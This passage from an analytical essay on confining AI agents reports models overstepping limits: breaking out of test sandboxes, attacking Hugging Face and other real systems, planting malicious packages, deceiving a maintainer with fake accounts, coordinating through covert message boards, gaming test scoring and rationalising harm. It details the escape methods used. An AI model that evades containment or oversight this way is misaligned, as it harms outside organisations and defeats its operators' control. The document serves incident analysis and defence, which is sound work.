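Anthropic concluded that long-tested hypervisors, system-call filters and container software had held, while its own code around them had failed. The settings flaws, the empty list and the approved-site leak all fit this pattern. So does the flaw described in NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*. Cowork checked that the disk image used to start its virtual machine was present and had the right version label, but not whether somebody had altered it. A program already running under the user's account could therefore plant code in later sessions. Checking the image's contents before each start would prevent this.

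Docker made a comparable mistake in its own sandbox for agents. The sandbox applied its list of approved sites to web traffic but not to the lookups that turn site names into addresses, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). This incomplete mediation was again in new code written to enforce a product's rules.

A Cowork escape published in July 2026, two months after Anthropic's account, is harder to assign to one side. Anthropic had written that the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. Researchers at the security company Accomplish AI found that on Macs it could also read and write the rest of the host's files, through a connection that only root inside the guest was meant to use. A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel let the agent become root and then read and change anything the Mac's user could. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork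 could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports the researchers' estimate that about 500,000 people had been exposed.

The guest's Linux kernel failed even though it was mature software, while the hypervisor worked as configured. The misconfigured file sharing did more damage than the kernel flaw. If Anthropic had shared only the chosen folder, the flaw would still have given the agent control of the virtual machine, but not access to the rest of the Mac's files. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although the next version of Cowork ran sessions in the cloud by default. The Next Web advised people who still ran Cowork locally to restrict file sharing and tighten the guest's settings.

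Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found few defences inside the virtual machine and said its outer boundary was "doing all the heavy lifting". Anthropic described this as deliberate. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms were outside the guest kernel and would still hold if an agent became root there, and Anthropic kept the other four minimal. This is reasonable only if the outer limits are narrow, and a connection to the whole disk made them very wide.

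gVisor has had flaws of its own as well. Before August 2018, its filter permitted a system call that could rename files on the host, according to a list at releasealert.dev. Anthropic's good experience with gVisor is also difficult for outsiders to check. Anyone can take apart Claude Code or Cowork's desktop application at home, but claude.ai's containers run on Anthropic's servers, so the lack of published escapes from them is weaker evidence.

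Anthropic is probably right to look first at the parts that developers write or configure themselves. Hypervisors and gVisor do much the same job for every customer, and many people have tested them. Each product needs its own decisions about which folder to share, which sites to approve and whose credentials to accept. A better hypervisor won't remove that custom work, but developers can keep the custom part small and limit what the agent gains when that part fails.

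## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

Cowork leaked files through a site that its proxy had to allow. In July 2026, a similar exception in one of OpenAI's test environments led to a far more serious escape. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from an internal service that had it. They used that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

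OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is shorter and dates from 16 July, when the company knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents wrote and how they worked together. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prepared it after spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

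### The intended confinement

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python, and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs were meant to have no internet access. Others could get web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central rules.

Agents that write and run software often need to install packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public sites and keeps copies for later requests. The agents requested packages through Artifactory, and many runs used the same credential to log in.

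The design was reasonable, because it kept the agents from contacting public sites directly. But it gave Artifactory an internet connection and storage that every run could reach, both of which the agents were supposed to lack. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to confine Artifactory too or be able to trust it. OpenAI in effect chose to trust it, although, as METR understands it, JFrog had not designed Artifactory to keep its users from communicating with one another.

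The incident centred on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

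### Notes in the package service

The trouble began in ordinary training runs. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. Because it needed the files, the agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach outside its sandbox by making Artifactory contact an external site. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory.

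Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents discovered such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents had not yet exploited any vulnerability, since the shared credential let them write files.

The message board was one of Lampson's storage channels, except that both the writers and the readers were confined. The usual remedy is to give each run separate storage or to stop runs from writing to shared storage. Preventing writes is harder than it sounds with a service like Artifactory, which records what its users request. According to METR, some agents in July left messages just by requesting pages with invented names, because Artifactory stored those names where others could see them.

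By 26 May, agents had also made Artifactory fetch outside pages. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, and a flaw let the agents choose other destinations. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The containers' network limits didn't stop these requests because they came from Artifactory, which was allowed to make them.

WebCache had a related weakness. It was meant to supply web content, but it also carried requests that changed things on outside services. On the same day, agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them through WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then set up a small program there to relay its requests to other sites.

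In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

### The outage and the first repair

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials, which let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They then installed extensions that ran commands inside Artifactory. Programs that grant privileges, such as sudo, have often had flaws like this, and any run that held the shared credential could exploit this one.

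A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed the service.

This time OpenAI found the unauthorised account and extensions and took the service offline. It built a new copy, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

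OpenAI's repairs removed the known flaws, but the new Artifactory still had the features that made such flaws useful to agents: an internet connection and storage that separate runs could change. Less than two days after it came online, agents reached an outside website again. Cursor's first repair to its command allowlist had been similarly short-lived.

### Back on the internet

The message board returned on 8 July. The agents now wrote their messages in directory names instead of in files. They no longer had the shared credential, but the rebuilt service accepted some requests without a login. Taking away the credential had therefore not separated the runs. A fuller repair would have given each run its own identity and storage.

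On 9 July, two agents independently gained root in the virtual machine around their containers. The second tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out by exploiting further flaws in Artifactory, the package service. The network controls had held against an agent with full control of the virtual machine, and failed only where OpenAI had deliberately made an exception for the package service.

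From 9 July, agents also tried to make one of OpenAI's test systems run their own container image. Artifactory interpreted the same request one way to determine where to fetch the image and another way to determine the name to store it under, so the agents could store their image under a trusted name. This was a check-use gap between two parts of the same program. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substituted image.

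Fetching pages through Artifactory was awkward, so the agents looked for a better connection. They found a hacking test that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. They took control of the customer's container and used it to relay their requests. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation had not been breached. The isolation did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents needed only the container's internet connection and could use it without escaping the container.

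### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host material about ExploitGym. On 10 July, one of them found 14 user credentials exposed in a public dataset there. It confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads and posted them to the message board.

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the processing server. The server opened those files with its own permissions and returned their contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Tymshare's compiler had the same flaw in how it handled a file name that a user supplied. About eleven hours later, agents used a second flaw, which let text in a dataset's settings run as code. The malicious PostScript documents that Janus was meant to contain worked in much the same way.

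The agents then exploited the processing servers' broad authority. Credentials on one server let an agent enter a privileged container and become root on the machine underneath. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one container to administrative or host-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its users' public models or datasets.

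Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July. Hugging Face concluded that agents let an attacker try many more routes and replace failed ones much faster. A system can therefore block nearly every attempt and still be breached.

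Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. By then the attack was already fading. METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the test ended their runs. Nobody has explained what it was, so the end of the attack is little evidence of how long either company's defences would have held.

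### Detection and disclosure

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems that day and read 956 stored secrets. One of the machines running Artifactory had a recently published, unpatched flaw in its Linux kernel, a familiar risk for containers. Agents already inside Artifactory found the published exploit, adapted it to the machine and escaped from Artifactory's container to the host. They then gained administrator access to the cluster. This escape played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

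In a separate run on the same day, agents using another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, which was enough to make them administrators again. Like a directory handle left open in a chroot, the leftover key gave later programs authority that nobody had meant to leave behind.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility the next day. Its first account called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that agents could use the network only to install packages.

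The incident may also have legal consequences. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose Claude models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Citing Bloomberg, she wrote that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' answers to questions it had sent in October. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales but exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers failures during internal tests.

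### Separate runs that pooled their discoveries

Almost every step so far has an older counterpart. The main exception is how the agents used the message board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, but METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

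Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). If 1,200 agents work in isolation, about one should escape. If they can communicate, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one finds a way out, which all 1,200 can then use. Tests that run agents separately, as SandboxEscapeBench does, don't measure this risk.

Human intruders have always shared their methods, and the Toronto students who kept finding holes in their restricted shell may well have done so too, but the programs they ran did not read one another's notes and change their plans. The OpenAI agents divided up the work, assigned tasks and set up mailboxes. Some with little budget left ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the results. METR believes that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of this,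 even if it ran for a very long time.

Agents also took instructions from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembled prompt injection, except that no outsider had planted the text. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, although many had written that it was outside their task. A few refused, including one that described the attack as "clearly unethical".

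METR's figures cover only part of the incident. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

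OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased the old messages, as restarting a service normally removes whatever an intruder has left in it. But it could not erase what the research model had learned, and that model had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels. Both behaviors became more serious problems as training went on. A later copy of the model could therefore be more likely to look for a message board, even on a clean machine.

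### Unknown flaws, found for a test score

The people who found zero-days in Unix were usually looking for them, but nobody asked these agents to attack Artifactory or Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the vulnerability named in the task, but OpenAI's report describes them exploiting at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and they found others at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, though OpenAI's models found some of those during the later review.

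METR found that the agents were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing its answers, which OpenAI had first thought was their reason for breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have submitted their flags on 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

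Impossible tasks made this behaviour much more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI counted any correct flag as a solution, however the model obtained it.

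Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked. They had large budgets and had learned in training that persistence is rewarded, and the test gave them no credit for reporting that a task was broken. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising such tasks and stopping. This should reduce the number of attempts, but it can't remove every impossible task from an agent's work, because files go missing and servers fail in ordinary offices too.

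The agents also ran without most of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the harness and standing instructions from those products reduced the rate at which models attacked systems outside their task by as much as a hundredfold. This suggests that the incident is a poor guide to how often Codex would do the same when a customer uses it. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. The true number might be lower, because most agents joined after reading what others had written, but one agent would be enough to find a flaw and post it for the rest.

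### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI required every run in this research environment to use a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It also cut off access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster.

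The virtual machines reduce the risk from sharing a kernel, and would have made the 19 July escape harder if Artifactory had been running inside one. They would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because two agents had already taken over a virtual machine on 9 July and still needed Artifactory to get out.

The second network layer helps if the first one fails, but only if the two don't make the same exceptions. Two layers that both allowed requests to Artifactory would have been no better than one. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. It had reason to add them, because on 19 July agents with stolen credentials created new connection points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet.

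Removing Artifactory was the most important repair. It took away both the deputy and the shared storage, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little machinery as possible. Agents can no longer fetch whatever package they need, but an operator can partly make up for this by installing packages before a run starts, as the NCSC recommends for the riskiest work.

OpenAI now also requires staff responding to the most serious alerts to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Better isolation would not have corrected the decision to let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, but this rule might have ended the run a week before Artifactory crashed.

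One deputy remains, a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. High-risk runs may still use it, and OpenAI can allow other runs to fetch live pages through it, case by case. This is much narrower than the old arrangement. Its safety depends on whether the service refuses requests that change other sites (WebCache did not refuse them in May) and whether it hides each run's requests from the others. It also depends on OpenAI correctly judging which runs are high-risk. That may be hard to tell from the task, since the agents that started the first message board were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file.

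## The Claude test runs left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws before they could reach Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems. Those tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the connection was open, so the models did not have to defeat any confinement first.

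### A boundary that nobody had checked

Irregular, an outside company, built all the tests involved. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until July, although one of the incidents dates from January.

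These runs count as escapes, but simple misconfiguration caused them. People relied on a description of the boundary without testing the boundary itself, as they did with the empty list of approved sites in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime.

A quick test from the model's own container would have found only part of the problem. One container had a direct internet connection, but in two of the other incidents the model got online through machines in the exercise that it could reach or take over. A tester therefore has to check the connections of all those machines too.

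Anthropic began its search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. At first it could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Claude's reading of transcripts that people could not check in full.

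### How each model treated a real target

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. After failing to find the hidden data on its intended target, it discovered that this company had almost the same name as the fictional one. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise.

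Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. A document in the exercise had suggested that the fictional company would install a package with that name. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that run new packages in sandboxes to check them. One vendor's scanner exposed a credential to the package, and Mythos 5 used it to get into the vendor's database. Leaving a useful credential in a sandbox meant for suspicious code is an old confinement mistake.

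Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. When the vendors' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 assumed they were scripted actors. According to *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), the package left enough public traces that an outsider had apparently identified it by early August.

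The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to a real company. When it recognised the company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the harness's command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. It almost never considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

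In three of the four incidents, the models turned to outside systems after the intended route had failed or disappeared, much as OpenAI's agents had done when they faced impossible tasks.

### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its makers intend. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

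On 9 September, Anthropic described two failures in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic still thought that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents, but it regretted using what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

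Experiments on the transcripts accounted for most of the change. Researchers restarted a model from a point in its own transcript, altered the evidence it saw, and recorded whether it still took the harmful action. In longer replays, another model simulated the responses of outside systems, so nothing reached the real internet. This method can show whether a piece of information affects what the model does, which its written reasoning alone can't.

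Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 percent of the results of its actions that way. So the model could recognise the evidence, but seldom did so during the task.

The researchers next replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they gave it stronger signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged that possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. Telling it bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

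The position of a warning also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction it has already read.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already accepted that its target was real, so a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining access was read-only. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it usually said yes, but when they asked who had given it, it always admitted that nobody had.

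The internal model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5 percent chance, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances aren't independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. But when the instructions offered a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay soon after its target disappeared.

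Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of doubt that they had not written down. It found a few in Mythos 5 but considered them inconclusive. The replays are stronger evidence, but they start partway through a transcript, so a model may continue a harmful course because the transcript already contains one.

### The simulated replication

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test more models from the beginning of a task. In the capture-the-flag version, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. A second set of tasks involved ordinary software work that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the edge of a simulated sandbox. The results cover eight models.

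| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious package and breaking into an outsider's system. Anthropic emphasises that the capture-the-flag figure fell from about 80 percent for Mythos 5 to about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did better than both newer models, which suggests that Mythos 5 was an exception more than it shows steady progress. The sandbox figures do show a downward trend. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic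 writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every scenario.

Anthropic advises caution about all these rates. An automated tester ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits.

A deeper problem is that the models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that something in the environment was fake. A model that attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation would do badly on this test but harm nobody. The test can't distinguish it from a dangerous model that makes the same judgement on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did, because the simulation contains no real targets to mistake for fake ones.

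Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but found that it had left some training exercises out of the final version, including ones that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. At the time, Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake, because a version trained on more of them showed less biased reasoning.

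Anthropic was investigating its own product, so outside findings would be stronger evidence. The company has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

### The British tests, with the internet on purpose

AISI reported a related incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that testers had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. AISI therefore does not regard the incident as an escape. The agents ran in virtual machines and did not try to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems.

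AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model searched GitHub for a project it thought the machine downloaded software from. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project's developers, who had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

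One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it had left behind. Separate runs could thus leave each other messages on GitHub, as OpenAI's agents had on Artifactory.

Some of the instructions were misconfigured and led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The incident also weakens Anthropic's July explanation for the Irregular tests. The false statement that there was no internet access may have made those incidents more likely, but Mythos 5 attacked strangers in a test where internet access was intentional.

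AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the GitHub attack. Long tasks exceed what a model can hold in its context, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

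After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay, even with as many as 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Only Opus 5.5 did not, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

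These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which one blunt sentence stopped the original attack. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the newest result, while AISI put its evidence in a summary of earlier work, where the momentum Anthropic described would have more effect. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that operators would normally state the limits of a task in the prompt. They also found that the gap between words and actions depended on the question they asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

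The models' arguments were often poor. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers recorded led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been ordinary errors, some should have led to the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

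Nothing in the history of chroot or seccomp depends on a confined program judging whether its environment is real. A word counter or a mail server makes the same system calls on a real machine as on a copy. With these models, a sentence in the prompt about the environment helped determine whether they attacked strangers' systems, and in the Irregular tests that sentence was false.

### Shared suppliers and new rules for testers

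Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because of incidents like these. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites its earlier reporting of breaches at three AI companies involving one test supplier, and treats the Claude incidents as a problem with the supply of tests rather than four separate model failures. That is right about the open internet connection, since one supplier's mistake can affect every company that buys its tests, but it doesn't explain why models in the same position behaved so differently.

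In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, inside a second sandbox if possible, and to confirm that each task can be solved. Anthropic has added software that blocks the action and ends the run if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

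Under the new rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction holds whatever the model finds, whereas a model that is wrongly told it has no access and then finds a connection has a reason to think the connection is fake.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The replays support this, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even with an explicit prohibition in its context.

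## What changes when the confined program can reason

The Unix record may still apply to agents, despite the Claude models' mistakes about what was real. The record is about confining programs, but ordinary programs rarely try to escape. Most of the escapes began with a person who read the error messages, guessed at the cause and tried something else, as the Toronto students did with their restricted shell. On this view an agent is like a clever user, and Unix administrators have decades of experience confining clever users.

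A good part of this objection is right, and comparing the agents with a human intruder whose time in a chroot jail was documented helps show how much.

### Berferd

In January 1991 an intruder using a stolen account at Stanford tried to get the password file from the machine that connected AT&T Bell Laboratories to the internet. *An Evening with Berferd* describes how Cheswick sent him a fake one. Five days later the intruder came back and tried to create an account for himself. Cheswick didn't want him on the real machine, so he pretended to be the computer, answering requests by hand and inventing a slow, badly run system to explain the delays. He called the intruder Berferd, after the account the man had chosen to attack.

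Berferd corrected his typing errors, tried other ways to log in and asked which services the machine offered. A little over three hours after he started, he tried to delete all its files, apparently to cover his tracks. Cheswick faked a disk crash. Berferd kept returning over the next week or so, even when Cheswick was at a conference and could answer him only about twice a day.

Cheswick then built a chroot "Jail". Local experts told him it would not be perfectly secure, but escape would be very difficult without compilers and certain other programs. He also removed programs that would have revealed who else was logged in and what was running, and a colleague filled the file tree with believable and tempting files. Berferd found the Jail and looked for several programs that Cheswick later learned contained Berferd's favourite security flaws. Cheswick doesn't report that Berferd ever got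 out.

The Jail's builders found it unconvincing, but Berferd seems not to have detected it, and apparently attributed its oddities to the strangeness of the machine. In a later version of the story, Cheswick (1994) admits that the hastily written tools contained errors that a more alert intruder might have noticed.

The Jail's main gap was the network, which chroot does not restrict. Berferd logged in again on 1 May and attacked about a hundred other sites from inside the Jail. He broke into none of them, and only three noticed the attacks. Cheswick closed the Jail on 3 May at his managers' request, and Berferd moved to a computer in Sweden.

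Cheswick concluded that the Jail had not been worth the effort and was "never quite secure". He would have preferred a throwaway machine, watched from a second machine that could not transmit. He also concluded that an intruder who gets a login will probably become root sooner or later. An agent with a shell starts with the equivalent of a login.

### Motives that come from the task

Berferd broke in because he was interested in military targets and wanted more machines through which to hide his connections. An agent usually has no reason of its own to break in, but its task can give it one.

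The first well-known instance appears in OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1-preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI had given the model a hacking exercise, but a bug kept the target machine from starting. The model searched the network for the cause and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the service that managed the host's containers. It briefly tried to repair the target. When that failed, it used the service to get the hidden data without attacking the target.

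OpenAI called this benign, the kind of troubleshooting it expects from a model, and OpenAI's security did not depend on the boundary the model had crossed. OpenAI also saw key elements of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same things useful, such as access and resources. Both descriptions seem fair. The same actions made this both good troubleshooting and an escape, so a rule against escaping would have had to forbid some of the troubleshooting. In December, however, OpenAI (2024) reported that the later o1 model had not done anything similar in its hacking tests.

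The best-known episode since then is weaker evidence about motive, because the escape was requested. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model, and the test gave no sign that the model could reach those computers or Anthropic's other internal systems.

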